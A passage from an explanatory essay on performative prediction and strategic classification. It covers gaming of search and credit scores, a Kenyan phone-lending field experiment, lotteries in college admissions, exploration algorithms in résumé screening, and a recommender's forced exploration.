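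The designer therefore has to commit to 0.59, because the evidence at that weight will always seem to favour a higher one. The owners also have to believe the commitment. If they expect the weight to rise next month, they will start preparing for it now, and the designer will lose the benefit of the lower weight before changing anything. Game theorists call the committed rule a *Stackelberg* solution, after a model in which one player moves first and the other responds.

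A dominant search engine or shopping site may be able to commit, but a lender with many competitors would find it harder. Borrowers open and close accounts to suit lenders in general. If only one lender gives less weight to credit scores, it hardly reduces this gaming, and it makes worse loans than its rivals. Frankel and Kartik therefore expect a competitive market to settle at the stable weight. They suggest that the same is true of colleges that use admission tests, and that more competition among colleges could therefore make admissions less accurate.

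In the model of performative power, competition limits a firm's power to steer people. Competition thus also takes away the firm's power to discourage gaming. A government could limit the weight all lenders give to a score. Lenders could also agree on a lower weight, but that would be collusion.

The benefit of commitment depends on how gaming ability varies across sites and how it relates to quality. If ability is unrelated to quality, the best committed weight is always between 79% and 100% of the stable one, so a designer who has already found the stable weight need not search far. The benefit can be much greater if better sites tend to game less. In an extreme case, the stable rule is barely better than ignoring the data, while the committed rule is almost perfect. If all sites have the same gaming ability, gaming doesn't obscure differences in quality, and commitment brings no benefit.

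The best weight can also be above the stable one. An employer may want people who are good at preparing for a test because they will also be good at learning the job. The employer then cares about *g* as well as *q*, and a higher weight reveals more about *g*. In the example with *k* = 1, the best weight is above the stable one if *g* makes up more than about 38% of what the employer wants to measure. A higher weight can also be right if people respond to it with useful effort.

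Frankel and Kartik consider only rules that multiply the feature by a fixed weight. They note that more flexible rules can usually do better. Simple rules are easier for outsiders to check, though, which helps make a commitment believable.

### When retraining never settles

The theorem of Perdomo and colleagues doesn't cover the search engine, because squared error isn't strongly convex for every site. A site whose feature is zero scores zero whatever the weight, so its error is constant. But the regression formula still shows when retraining converges. Close to the stable weight, each round multiplies the remaining gap by −2(1 − *b*). For *k* = 1 this is −0.64, so the weight overshoots each time but gets closer.

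As *k* grows, the stable weight falls. At *k* = 4 it reaches 0.5 and the multiplier reaches −1. Above that, the gap grows each round until the weight alternates between two values, which are 0.72 and 0.28 for *k* = 5. The error is 1.45 in rounds with the high weight, which is worse than ignoring the feature, and 0.55 in rounds with the low weight. On average, the retrained rule is no better than ignoring the feature. A committed weight of 0.39 would have an error of 0.49.

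A stable weight of 0.47 still exists for *k* = 5, and anyone who knows *k* can find it by solving an equation. With many weights, finding a stable rule may be impossible in practice. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, proved that the problem becomes hard almost as soon as the factor εβ/γ passes 1. In the worst case, it is then as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, for which nobody knows an efficient method. This holds even with squared error and data that shift in proportion to the rule.

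A designer could add a penalty on large weights, which makes the error curve bend more and so brings the factor back below 1. Anagnostides and colleagues warn that a penalty strong enough to do this may remove the stable rules worth finding.

Farina and Perdomo published another solution the same year. Their designer refits the rule to all past data rather than only the latest round, keeps every version, and picks one at random for each prediction. If the error is strongly convex, this mixture approaches stability, meaning that no single rule would have a lower average error on the data the mixture produces. The proof makes no assumption about how people respond, so the result holds even if a small change in the rule causes an abrupt change in their behaviour.

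In the earlier example, every driver uses the bridge if the forecast is below 50%, and none do if it is 50% or higher. A service that copies the previous day's outcome will forecast 0%, 100%, 0%, 100%, and be completely wrong every day. If it publishes the average of all past days, its forecasts will be 0%, 100%, 50%, 33%, 50%, 40%, 50%, 43% and so on, approaching 50%. The squared error falls from 1 to about 0.25, which is the best any single forecast can achieve here.

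Retraining on all past data also stops the cycle in the search engine example with *k* = 5. If each round adds the same amount of data, the weight settles at 0.47 without randomisation. Its error is then 0.53, which is higher than the committed weight's error of 0.49. Pooling past data and randomising make a rule stable, but a designer who wants the lowest error still has to find out how people respond.

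### Learning and steering

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate learning from steering by comparing the new rule θ with the rule φ that produced the existing data:

Risk(θ, D(θ)) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

The first term is the new rule's error on the existing data. A designer reduces it by learning, and retraining targets only this term. The bracket is the change in error when people respond to the new rule, and a designer who makes it negative is steering.

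Suppose the search engine moves from the stable weight of 0.68 to the committed weight of 0.59. On the existing data, this raises the error from 0.318 to 0.330, so the engine gets worse at learning. The site owners' response then lowers the error by 0.041, to 0.289, so the whole benefit of commitment in this example comes from steering.

This kind of steering is hard to object to, because the scores become more accurate and the owners waste less effort. In Frankel and Kartik's model, the burden of gaming rises with the square of the weight, so it falls by about a quarter.

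Steering can also lower the error by harming people. Perdomo and colleagues describe a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast, and the same arithmetic applies to a school that forecasts exam results. Suppose the school has a stronger and a weaker group of students, equal in size. If it forecasts a 50% chance of passing for everyone, 70% of the stronger group and 30% of the weaker group pass. Forecasts affect students' confidence, so each percentage point that a student's forecast is above or below 50% moves their real chance of passing by 0.2 points in the same direction.

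The stable forecasts are 75% for the stronger group and 25% for the weaker one, and both come true. The optimal forecasts are 83% and 17%, but they lead to pass rates of 77% and 23%. Although these forecasts are wrong, their average squared error is lower (0.183 instead of 0.188), because individual results are easier to predict when pass rates are closer to 0% or 100%. The school improves its accuracy score by exaggerating, and the weaker group's pass rate falls from 25% to 23% as a result.

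A designer can guard against rewarding a rule for making people more predictable by measuring error on the population as it would be without the rule. *Optimal Regularization for Performative Learning* (Cyffers, Mirrokni and Mondelli, 2026) does this partly for that reason. In its model, a feature matters more for the outcome once a rule gives it weight. For example, if lenders charge higher interest to people with short credit histories, short histories may become a better sign of default.

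Suppose a feature with a variance of 1 has a true weight of 2, and each unit of weight in the rule adds 0.2 to the feature's real effect. Retraining settles at 2/(1 − 0.2) = 2.5, which fits the new data perfectly but overstates how much the feature would matter without the rule. Cyffers and colleagues add a penalty on large weights, λ, which makes the result 2/(1 + λ − 0.2). A penalty of 0.2 brings the weight back to 2.

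More generally, they found that the best penalty is proportional to the average strength of the effect. When several features have effects of different strengths, a single penalty can't cancel them all, so some error remains. The designer also needs to estimate the average strength, which is hard if the rule has been in use for years.

Judging a rule by a population it has not affected would also give it no credit for changing behaviour in useful ways. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) discusses job centres that predict which newly unemployed people will stay out of work for a long time, and offer training to those at high risk. The training is meant to make those predictions wrong by helping people find work sooner.

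But the job centre also learns less about who would have struggled without help. Using German labour records, Rodemann and colleagues calculated an upper limit on how much a model's error in the wider population could exceed its error in the sample used to fit it. The limit rose as the centres assigned more people to job training. A model tested in Bavaria therefore has a weaker guarantee for the rest of Germany if the centres act on more of its predictions.

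### Can an accurate forecast leave everyone worse off?

In the school example, the designer caused harm by trying to minimise the error that remained after people responded. Retraining for accuracy can also do harm, even if nobody intends to steer people's behaviour. *Performative Prediction on Games and Mechanism Design* (Góis, Mofakhami and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a group that faces a shared danger, such as an epidemic. Each member can pay to help prevent it, and everyone is safe if enough members pay. A forecaster publicly predicts who will pay.

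Suppose there are ten people, and five have to pay for the group to be safe. People who believe the forecast will pay only if it names exactly four others, because their payment makes a difference only then. If the forecast names five people, each of them sees four others named and pays. The other five see that enough people will pay without them and keep their money, so the forecast comes true and the group is safe.

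If the first forecast names seven people, everyone sees at least six others on the list, so nobody pays. The forecaster retrains on this result and predicts that nobody will pay. Nobody does, because one person can't prevent the disaster alone, and from then on the forecast is always right. If the first forecast names four people, the six who are not on the list all pay. The next forecast names those six, and then nobody pays.

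Retraining ends with nobody in this group paying unless the first forecast is exactly five. If every number from zero to ten is equally likely as the first forecast, the chance that nobody ends up paying is 91%. Góis and colleagues proved that this probability approaches 100% as the group grows. The proof assumes that everyone believes the forecast completely and that each person's payment affects the whole group.

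Further simulations placed 20 people in a network and had them trust the forecaster less after it made mistakes. A forecaster trained for accuracy still produced very little cooperation unless few people needed to pay. One trained to increase cooperation produced more, but its forecasts were less accurate, and its training relied on knowing how people made decisions.

Góis and colleagues rule out deliberately false forecasts as unethical. But a forecast of five payers and a forecast of none would both come true, so the forecaster can't choose between them on accuracy. Either forecast steers the outcome, so the forecaster can only ask which outcome is better for the people concerned.

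The other cases also differ in how the change affects the people being steered. Site owners lose little when they stop stuffing their pages with phrases, and unemployed people gain from training that works, but weaker students lose when the school discourages them. The measured error falls for the site owners and the students and may rise for the unemployed people, so it can't show which kind of steering is acceptable. A designer's good intentions are also a poor guide if the designer gains from the change. Góis and colleagues mention recommender systems that might make people more anxious because anxious people use them more. Such a system could predict its users' behaviour very well.

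## How should a score be built when some features can be faked and others improved?

The search engine in the previous section used a single feature, so its designer could only choose how much weight to give it. Most scores combine many features, some easier to fake than others, so a designer can also shift weight between them.

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues introduced the standard model of this problem in *Strategic Classification* (2016). A designer announces a rule for accepting people, and each person then changes their features if acceptance is worth more to them than the money or effort the change takes.

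Suppose a lender wants to accept applicants whose true score is at least 60 out of 100. A loan is worth $2,000 to each applicant and faking one point costs $100, so nobody will fake more than 20 points. With a cutoff of 60, everyone with a true score of 40 or more gets a loan. The lender can fix this by raising the cutoff to 80. Applicants with true scores of 60 or more can reach it for $2,000 or less, but anyone below 60 would have to spend more than the loan is worth.

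The lender's decisions are then correct, but some qualified applicants have to pay to fake a higher score. Someone with a true score of 70 has to spend $1,000 on faking ten points, and an honest applicant with the same score gets no loan. If true scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, the higher cutoff doesn't reduce total spending on faking, because a fifth of applicants spend an average of $1,000 each with either cutoff. The higher cutoff only shifts that spending from unqualified applicants to qualified ones.

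Raising the cutoff works only when everyone faces the same cost of faking. Suppose half of the applicants can fake a point for $50, and so will fake up to 40 points. A cutoff of 80 lets in people from this half with true scores between 40 and 60. A cutoff of 100 keeps them out but also excludes people from the other half with true scores between 60 and 80. Every cutoff from 80 to 100 wrongly admits or rejects 10% of applicants.

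With many features, even finding a rule close to the best can be too hard for any known efficient method. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues proved this for the general case, and gave an efficient method that works under certain assumptions about how hard it is for people to change their features.

### Why a bank may do better with less information

Banks often rely on a score from a company that doesn't lend money. *Scoring Strategic Agents* (Ball, 2024) models a borrower, a scoring company and a bank. The borrower can distort each feature with some effort, for example by spreading purchases over several credit cards so that each card looks less heavily used. The company announces how it will combine the features into a score. The bank sees only the score and bases its decision on its best estimate of the borrower's quality.

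Ball found that the most accurate score of this kind generally underweights some features, to discourage distortion, and overweights others, to keep the score correct on average. An example with two features shows why it does both. Suppose a borrower's quality is the sum of two unrelated traits, each with a variance of 1. Feature A measures the first trait, and borrowers can fake it exactly as site owners did in the search engine example with *k* = 1. Feature B measures the second trait, and nobody can fake it. If the bank knew nothing, the error, measured as before, would be 2.

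| What the bank sees or promises | Weight on A | Weight on B | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees both features | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.318 |
| Sees only the best score | 0.62 | 1.08 | 0.299 |
| Commits to the best decision rule | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.289 |

The bank would do best if it could commit to a weight of 0.59 on A, but a bank with competitors may be unable to. If the scoring company instead used weights of 0.59 on A and 1.00 on B, the bank would notice that borrowers' quality was, on average, 8% further from the mean than their scores, and would adjust every score to match. Borrowers would foresee this and fake more. The company therefore puts extra weight on B to make the score right on average, which leaves the bank no reason to adjust it.

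If the bank could see the features behind this score, it would want to raise the weight on A to 0.72. Like the search engine that kept retraining, it would end up at 0.68. With only the score, the bank can't tell whether a borrower did well on A or on B, so it can't make the change. Hiding the features gives the bank about two-thirds of the benefit of full commitment in this example. The bank would lose that benefit if it could also buy the borrower's file.

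The company should reduce a feature's weight more if people differ more in how easily they can fake it. It should also reduce the weight more if the undistorted feature is more informative about quality, presumably because such a feature would otherwise carry a lot of weight and attract a lot of faking. Ball also shows that adding random noise to a linear score doesn't make decisions more accurate.

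### An experiment with phones in Kenya

To apply this theory, a designer needs to know how hard each feature is to fake. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, measured this in Nairobi and used the results to build a rule, in what they believe is the first field test of its kind. At the time, 27% of Kenyan adults had an outstanding loan from a digital lender, and such lenders typically judge applicants by how they use their phones. One fraudster had used 30 SIM cards to study a lender's decisions for several months, then borrowed $30,000 in a day and disappeared.

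Financial regulations kept the researchers from lending money. Instead, they gave 1,557 smartphone owners an app that recorded how they used their phones and paid them each week. In some weeks the payment didn't depend on phone use, which showed how people usually behaved. In others, the app paid a random amount for one behaviour, such as 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for every call received.

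If a small payment changes a behaviour a lot, that behaviour must be easy to fake. In the fitted model, a typical person paid one cent per action sends about 29 extra texts a week, but makes only two extra calls and receives only one extra call. Faking was also twice as easy for someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability as for someone at the 10th.

The researchers assumed that the cost of faking rises with the square of the change, which leads to a simple prediction for each behaviour:

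behaviour under a rule = usual behaviour + (gaming ability × weight in the rule) / cost of faking

They then trained two kinds of rule to predict characteristics such as income. The standard rule used LASSO, a form of regression that keeps only the most useful features, and assumed that people would go on behaving as usual. The robust rule minimised the error that the model predicted after people had responded. The researchers averaged this error over many possible gaming abilities, since a rule in use can't tell who is good at faking. Both rules used at most three behaviours, so that people could read them on a small screen. For income, the rules added or subtracted these amounts for each action:

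| Behaviour | Standard rule (cents) | Robust rule (cents) |
|---|---|---|
| Call made | +0.63 | +0.54 |
| Text sent | −0.40 | −0.11 |
| Text received | +0.07 | 0 |
| Text sent or received in the evening | 0 | −0.12 |

The robust rule relies less on the total number of texts, which people can easily change, and keeps most of the weight on calls.

In the last part of the experiment, the app offered people up to 1,000 shillings if it guessed that they had a particular characteristic, such as a high income. Some people, chosen at random, learned only which characteristic the app was guessing. The others also saw the formula and a calculator that showed what they could earn. The error is the typical gap between what the app paid and what it would have paid if its guesses had been right, averaged over all the characteristics.

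| Situation | Error of standard rule | Error of robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Usual behaviour, no incentive | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| Secret rule | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Disclosed rule | $4.64 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the standard rule raised its error by 23%. Replacing the secret standard rule with a disclosed robust one raised error by 9.3%, less than half as much. When both rules were public, the robust rule's error was 11% lower than the standard rule's, a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

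The gain for income alone was 5% and could easily be due to chance. Phone use explained less than 3% of the variation in income and in intelligence. For both, even a rule that nobody gamed would reduce error by only 1% or 2% compared with paying everyone the same amount. In an online appendix from August 2026, Björkegren and colleagues explain that they chose characteristics partly because the two rules differed enough, so the average gain may be larger than for a random selection. On the other hand, a programming mistake affected the robust rules until late January 2020, near the end of the experiment. The researchers estimate that the median robust rule still achieved 90% of the improvement that the corrected method predicts.

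The model was better at ranking rules than at predicting their errors. It predicted an error of $7.78 for the disclosed standard rules, far above the actual $4.64. This suggests that a designer may not need precise costs, as long as the estimates show which features to avoid. The researchers also asked 13 experts and 158 online workers to guess how much people would change each behaviour for a given payment. The costs implied by these guesses correlated only loosely with the measured ones (0.30). But in simulations, a disclosed income rule based on the guesses had an error of $3.64, compared with $3.59 using the measured costs and $3.88 for a standard rule. The guesses didn't improve the rule for intelligence.

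The researchers also simulated two common alternatives. Retraining the standard rule brought its performance close to the robust rule's after about four rounds, but it then got worse, and for intelligence it ended up below where it had started. A rule that left out all the easily faked behaviours also did worse than the robust rule, because some of those behaviours were useful predictors.

### Does secrecy work?

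Secrecy worked well in the Kenyan experiment. When the standard rule was kept secret, its error was only 3% higher than under usual behaviour, because people who knew only the goal often guessed wrong about how to reach it. Across all the rules, 39% of the estimated changes in behaviour were in the direction the rule rewarded when the formula was secret, compared with 75% when people could see it.

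But the conditions favoured secrecy. Challenges lasted only a week, and nobody received a secret challenge after seeing a disclosed rule for the same characteristic. A lender's customers can experiment on their own, as the man with 30 SIM cards did, and they can continue for months and share what they learn. A robust rule is therefore useful even to a lender that wants to keep its rule secret. It reduces accuracy by about 2% if nobody fakes anything, but it limits the damage if customers discover the rule.

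A lender could also disclose its rule only vaguely. If people dislike risk, uncertainty about the weights makes them less willing to fake. Björkegren and colleagues point out that vagueness defeats a main purpose of disclosure, which is to let people know how they are judged. EU data protection law requires organisations to give people meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions. Ball's scoring company avoids this conflict because borrowers know the rule and only the bank lacks information.

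If people can improve as well as fake, keeping the scoring rule secret also weakens their incentive to improve. For example, an applicant who doesn't know that a lender values steady saving has less reason to start saving.

### Which efforts can a score encourage?

Kleinberg and Raghavan's *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (2019) models people who divide their effort among several activities, each of which raises one or more features. The designer sees the features but not the activities.

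Suppose a teacher grades students on a test and on homework. An hour of studying adds 3 points to each mark. An hour spent preparing to cheat adds 5 points to the test mark, and an hour of copying adds 5 to the homework mark. If the final grade depends only on the test, students will cheat. If the test and homework count equally, an hour of studying adds 3 points to the final grade and an hour of cheating or copying adds only 2.5, so students will study. Any weight on the test between 40% and 60% has this effect. A teacher who chose the weights by how well past marks predicted ability might put 80% on the test, which would encourage cheating.

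Now suppose cheating and copying each add 7 points an hour. Half an hour of each adds 3.5 points to each mark, which beats an hour of studying whatever the weights are. The teacher then has to change what the marks measure, for instance by supervising the test more closely. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved more generally that a score can't encourage an activity if some other mix of activities raises every feature at least as much for less effort. If there is no such mix, a weighted sum of the features is enough to encourage it.

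Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2023), in *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation*, an earlier version of the Kenyan paper, note that using only features that cause good outcomes can encourage productive effort but may make predictions less accurate. They also suggest that a designer who cares about the people being scored can count the costs they bear in faking as part of the error. In their simulations, this typically moved weight towards behaviours that were even harder to fake.

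### When the most accurate rule rewards the wrong people

A rule can also make behaviour worse, and a designer who cares only about accuracy may prefer such a rule. Penn (2025), in *Optimal classification with endogenous behavior*, studies rules that reward people for behaving well, based on an imperfect signal of what they did. People know the rule before they choose how to behave.

Suppose an insurer wants to give a discount only to careful drivers. A sensor in the car records a sharp stop for one in ten careless drivers and never for a careful one. Out of 100 drivers, 30 would drive carefully if it didn't affect their chance of a discount. If careful driving raises that chance by 10 percentage points, 50 will drive carefully, and if it lowers the chance by 10 points, only 10 will.

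| Who gets the discount | Careful drivers | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 30 | 30 |
| Drivers without a sharp stop | 50 | 55 |
| Nobody | 30 | 70 |
| Drivers with a sharp stop | 10 | 81 |

The most accurate rule gives the discount to drivers who stop sharply. This makes careful driving a disadvantage, so 90 of the 100 drivers are careless. The insurer correctly refuses 81 of them, but it gives the discount to the other nine and to none of the ten careful drivers.

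Penn calls this a *negative threshold* rule because it rewards people whose signal falls below a cutoff, while an ordinary threshold rule rewards those above it. Penn proved that one of these two types is always at least as accurate as any other rule, provided that a higher signal always makes good behaviour more likely. The proof compares rules that give people the same incentive. Because the same number of people behave well under each of these rules, the rules differ in accuracy only by how well they sort people, and some cutoff rule always sorts at least as well as any more complicated one.

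In Penn's example, the signal follows a bell curve and people differ in how burdensome they find good behaviour. The best ordinary cutoff classifies people correctly about 79% of the time, and 81% of people behave well. The best negative threshold is correct about 80% of the time, but only 13% behave well. A designer who cared only about accuracy would choose the negative threshold for a gain of about one percentage point. A designer who wanted as many people as possible to behave well would use an ordinary cutoff halfway between the averages of the two signal distributions. Then 88% would behave well, but the cutoff would be correct only 69% of the time.

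Ordinary retraining wouldn't lead the insurer to the negative rule. With 90 careless drivers in the data, refusing everyone fits best, so the insurer would switch to that. Reaching the negative rule requires a designer who predicts how people will respond and then commits to the rule. Commitment made the search engine more accurate and saved site owners some effort, but here it makes the roads more dangerous, because drivers change how they really drive and accuracy measures only whether the insurer's decisions match their driving.

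### Softening a ranking

The lender and the insurer could accept any number of people, but a college has a fixed number of places, so its applicants also compete with one another. In *Strategic ranking*, Liu, Garg and Borgs (2022) model applicants who differ in skill but find a given amount of effort equally hard. They prove that each applicant's chance of admission is the same as it would be if nobody made any effort. Applicants work only to avoid losing their position to others who are also working.

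Suppose a college has 20 places for every 100 applicants, each worth $10,000 to the person who gets it. An applicant's test score is 100 × skill × effort. Skill runs evenly from 0 for the weakest applicant to 1 for the strongest, and an effort of *e* costs $10,000 × *e*². If the college admits the top 20 scorers, the applicant at the 80th percentile of skill is just willing to spend $10,000 to get in. That effort produces a score of 80, which becomes the cutoff. The college could instead hold a lottery among the top 40, giving each a 50% chance of a place.

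| Per 100 applicants | Admit the top 20 | Lottery among the top 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Score needed | 80 | 42 |
| Total cost of effort | $160,000 | $120,000 |
| Value of places minus cost of effort | $40,000 | $80,000 |
| Average skill of those admitted | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Average score of all applicants | 16 | 17 |

The applicants between the 60th and 80th percentiles gain because they now have a chance of a place. Most of the top 20 gain too, even though their chance is halved. For the applicant at the 90th percentile, the lost chance is worth $5,000, but the saving in effort is about $5,700. Only the top four lose, since they could reach the old score with fairly little effort. The bottom 60 make no effort and get no place under either rule.

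The college loses the most, because it admits students with lower scores and less skill. Liu and colleagues proved that a college limited to two levels of admission chance gets the highest scores by admitting the top applicants outright. They measure the benefit to society by the average score of all applicants, on the view that better-educated people are more productive. In this example the lottery raises that average slightly, because twice as many people make an effort.

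Colleges can also make a ranking less precise by pooling students, which means reporting only the band of ranks each student falls in. Students in the same band have the same chance at each college that fills places from it, even when those colleges differ in quality, so they have no reason to compete with one another. In *Pareto Improvements in the Contest for College Admissions*, Krishna, Lychagin and colleagues (2022) looked for bands that would leave no student worse off. A student near the top of a band can expect a slightly worse college than before, but may save enough effort to be better off overall. Using data on admissions in Turkey, the researchers estimated that a large share of the lowest-ranked students could be pooled without making any student worse off, and a laboratory experiment generally supported their predictions.

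Pooling the lowest scores into one band leaves the most selective colleges with the same students as before. Among the colleges that admit from the band, the better ones lose because they get a random mix of its students instead of the best, and the weaker ones gain. Students gain only to the extent that preparing for the exam is a burden with no lasting benefit. If preparing also teaches them something they will use later, pooling reduces that learning for the students who have the most to learn.

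## How much should a ranking or screening system experiment?

A college that holds a lottery among its top 40 applicants admits some students it would otherwise have turned down, so it learns how such students do. This is a form of exploration. The college passes over applicants who looked better this year, but in later years it knows more about whom to admit.

A system that never explores can stay wrong forever. Suppose a firm can interview one applicant each week, and must always choose between an economics graduate and a theatre graduate. It has already interviewed 400 economics graduates, of whom 30% succeeded, and four theatre graduates, of whom one succeeded. If it always picks the applicant with the higher estimated chance of success, it will pick the economics graduate every week, because its estimates are 30% and 25%. Even if theatre graduates' true success rate were 40%, the firm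 would never find out, because its estimate for them can't change unless it interviews more of them.

A firm can underestimate theatre graduates without unusual luck. If four of them each have a 40% chance of success, there is a 48% chance that at most one succeeds. A firm that overestimated them would interview more of them, see them fail, and correct its estimate.

Statisticians call this a *bandit problem*, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits, because a gambler also has to choose between a machine with a known payout and one that might be better. A common solution is the *upper-confidence-bound* (UCB) rule, which ranks each case by the most optimistic value that the data reasonably allow:

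score = estimate + bonus for uncertainty

For a yes-or-no outcome with *n* past cases, a suitable bonus is 1/√*n*, which is about the greatest distance there can be between the estimate and the top of its 95% confidence interval.

| | Economist | Theatre graduate |
|---|---|---|
| Past interviews | 400 | 4 |
| Estimated chance of success | 30% | 25% |
| Bonus (1/√*n*) | 5 points | 50 points |
| Score | 35 | 75 |

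The firm now interviews the theatre graduate. The bonus shrinks with every interview, so if theatre graduates succeed only 10% of the time, they will fall behind economists after about 16 interviews in total. The 12 extra interviews will have produced two or three fewer successes than interviewing economists would have. If theatre graduates succeed 40% of the time, the firm will keep choosing them and gain one extra success in every ten interviews for as long as it hires. The chance that it gives up on them after a long run of bad luck is now below 1%.

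The right amount of exploration therefore depends on how many decisions remain. A firm with 20 interviews left could gain only about two successes from the experiment, while a firm with thousands left could gain hundreds.

### Exploration in hiring

Li and colleagues (*Review of Economic Studies*, 2026) applied this idea to résumé screening at the Fortune 500 firm described earlier. They had 88,666 applications from January 2016 to April 2019 for jobs in areas such as consulting, financial analysis and data science. They trained two algorithms on the 2,617 people the firm had interviewed before 2018. Each algorithm then selected from the 39,947 people who applied later, picking as many as the firm actually interviewed.

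Both algorithms began with the same estimate of the chance that the firm would hire an applicant after an interview. The supervised algorithm, which is the usual kind in commercial software, picked the people with the highest estimates. The exploring algorithm added a bonus:

score = estimated chance + 1.96 × √((*x* − *x̄*)′ V⁻¹ (*x* − *x̄*))

Here *x* lists an applicant's features and *x̄* lists the averages of those features. V grows with the amount of past data and with how much each feature varied in it. The bonus is therefore large for applicants whose features are rare in the firm's records. With a single yes-or-no feature, the square root is close to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of past cases with the rare value. Both algorithms updated their estimates after every 100 applicants.

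Many vendors train their software to predict whom recruiters will choose, or count every rejected applicant as a failure. Li and colleagues avoided both methods because both treat a recruiter's decision as if it measured the applicant's quality.

| People chosen for interview | Recruiters | Supervised algorithm | Exploring algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black or Hispanic | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |
| Women | 34% | 41% | 38% |
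| Hired after interview (estimated for the algorithms) | 10% | 32% | 27% |

Black and Hispanic people made up 13% of applicants, so the exploring algorithm chose them at almost twice their share of the pool. It was not instructed to increase diversity. Black and Hispanic applicants received slightly larger bonuses on average, partly because few of them were in the data and partly because of other features that went with their race or ethnicity.

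The hiring figures for the algorithms are estimates, because most of the people they chose never had an interview. Li and colleagues dealt with the missing outcomes in three ways.

The researchers began with applicants the firm had interviewed, whose outcomes were known. They inferred the recruiters' preferences from the kinds of people recruiters tended to choose, then selected the top half of applicants under each method. The firm had hired 17% of the people selected only by the exploring algorithm, compared with 6% of those selected only by the recruiters' preferences. This comparison is unfair to recruiters if their skill lies mainly in rejecting hopeless applicants, because those applicants never reach an interview and so are not in the sample.

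The percentages in the table come from inverse propensity weighting, which fails if recruiters relied on something that the data omit. They had little chance to, because they never met the applicants and generally saw only standardised information from an online form. The firm also assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and the people chosen by strict recruiters did no better than those chosen by lenient ones. If recruiters had been spotting talent that the data don't show, the people chosen by strict recruiters should have done better.

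Finally, Li and colleagues used the random assignment to study borderline applicants, who get an interview only if they are assigned a lenient recruiter. The firm hired about 8.5% of these applicants with high scores from the exploring algorithm and 6.3% of those with low scores. The difference is in the expected direction but smaller than its standard error. The evidence that an algorithm could almost triple the firm's hiring rate therefore comes mainly from the weighting.

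### What the hiring study could not observe

Both algorithms ran on past data, so they could learn only from applicants the firm had already chosen to interview. Suppose the exploring algorithm chose 50 theatre graduates, but the firm had interviewed only five of them. The algorithm could update on only those five outcomes, so it would learn slowly. If the recruiters had picked the best five, it would also become too optimistic about the rest.

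Li and colleagues saw no sign that either algorithm learned during the 16 months. The exploring algorithm's estimated hiring rate was five points lower than the supervised one's, which may be a result of exploring, although the two were about equal by the end. The researchers found a benefit from learning only in simulations. When they made the success rate of Black applicants climb gradually to 100%, the exploring algorithm responded much sooner than the supervised one, which rarely chose Black applicants and so got little data on the improvement. When they made a minority group's success rate fall instead, the exploring algorithm sharply cut the number of people it chose from that group.

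Being hired is also an imperfect measure of quality. It depends on interviewers, who may be prejudiced, and on whether the applicant accepts the offer. The results were similar when the algorithms predicted job offers instead, which removes the effect of the applicant's choice but not of the interviewers' prejudices. The firm had performance ratings for only 180 of the people it hired and promotion records for 233. Among these, the people recruiters would have favoured tended to get worse ratings, while higher scores from some of the algorithms went with better ratings or more promotions. That is reassuring, but the samples are small and include nobody the firm rejected.

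Some of the gain in diversity remained when Li and colleagues removed race, ethnicity and gender from the algorithm's data. The share of Black and Hispanic people among those chosen fell from 24% to 14%, still above the recruiters' 9.4%. The share of Asian people rose from 43% to 63%. Asian applicants were common in this pool, which had reduced their bonus when the algorithm could see race, but their education and work histories were less common.

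The researchers also gave the supervised algorithm a quota, so that its choices matched the racial mix of the applicants. This cut its estimated hiring rate to about 10%. They suggest the quota was too rigid, because it required about one Black or Hispanic person from every 100 applicants, whether that batch contained several strong candidates or none.

Trying someone out in a job costs more than an interview. *Sequential Hiring of Contingent Workers Through Learning-Based Optimization* (Lee, Chao and Duenyas, 2026) models a firm that learns about temporary workers by employing them. The firm pays a fee for each replacement and may have to wait until a new worker is free. The paper's hiring rule also favours workers with high upper bounds, but it changes the team less often as data accumulate. When switching is expensive, a firm should run fewer, longer experiments.

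### An experiment by accident

A platform can also explore unintentionally. During the week of the sleep-reminder campaign on the Chinese video platform, late-night use rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18% among users assigned to the boost. Total use stayed about 0.8% to 1% higher for the next six weeks. Only about 16% of the treated users saw a reminder because of the boost, which implies that their late-night use nearly doubled during the campaign. That is a large effect for one clip that generally lasted less than 30 seconds.

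Luo and colleagues attribute this to *forced exploration*, in which the campaign made the recommender show celebrity clips to people who had seldom seen any. The researchers assume that the platform changes its recommendations only when new evidence passes some threshold. Ordinary use never produced enough evidence, but in their account the reactions to the campaign did, and the resulting update outlasted the boost.

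Several findings support this account. If the reminders had worked only through persuasion or novelty, their effect should have faded soon after the campaign. If celebrities had simply made people fonder of the app, people should have watched more live streams too, but they did not. (The short-video recommender doesn't control live streams.)

People watched a slightly larger share of the videos in almost every category, and the increase was not clearly larger for categories related to celebrities. Luo and colleagues take this as a sign that the recommender had become better at choosing videos within each category. The clips might also have worked as advertisements for celebrity content and anything related to it. That could explain why the types of video that had often appeared alongside celebrity content gained the most space in people's feeds, but it should also have made people more willing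 to watch those types when they appeared.

A comparison of user groups provides weaker evidence for this account. Under this account, the change should be largest among users who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content, because the recommender had the most to learn about them. The celebrity share of their feeds did rise most, by 1.1% to 1.7%, but the differences between groups are not statistically significant.

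The timing is also consistent with a simpler explanation. The share of games in people's feeds rose by 3.9% during the campaign week and by the same amount over the following eight weeks, so the change happened within days. The recommender uses the time of day to score videos. If it shows more games and anime at night, staying up later would change a person's daily feed even if the recommender had learned nothing new. Luo and colleagues argue that habit would repeat people's old viewing patterns rather than change their feeds, but a new habit of watching at a different hour could both keep people watching at that hour and change what they are shown.

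If the forced-exploration account is right, exploration made the recommender better at keeping people watching, as it was designed to do, but the people who stayed up later to watch did not necessarily benefit.

### Persuading people to try something new

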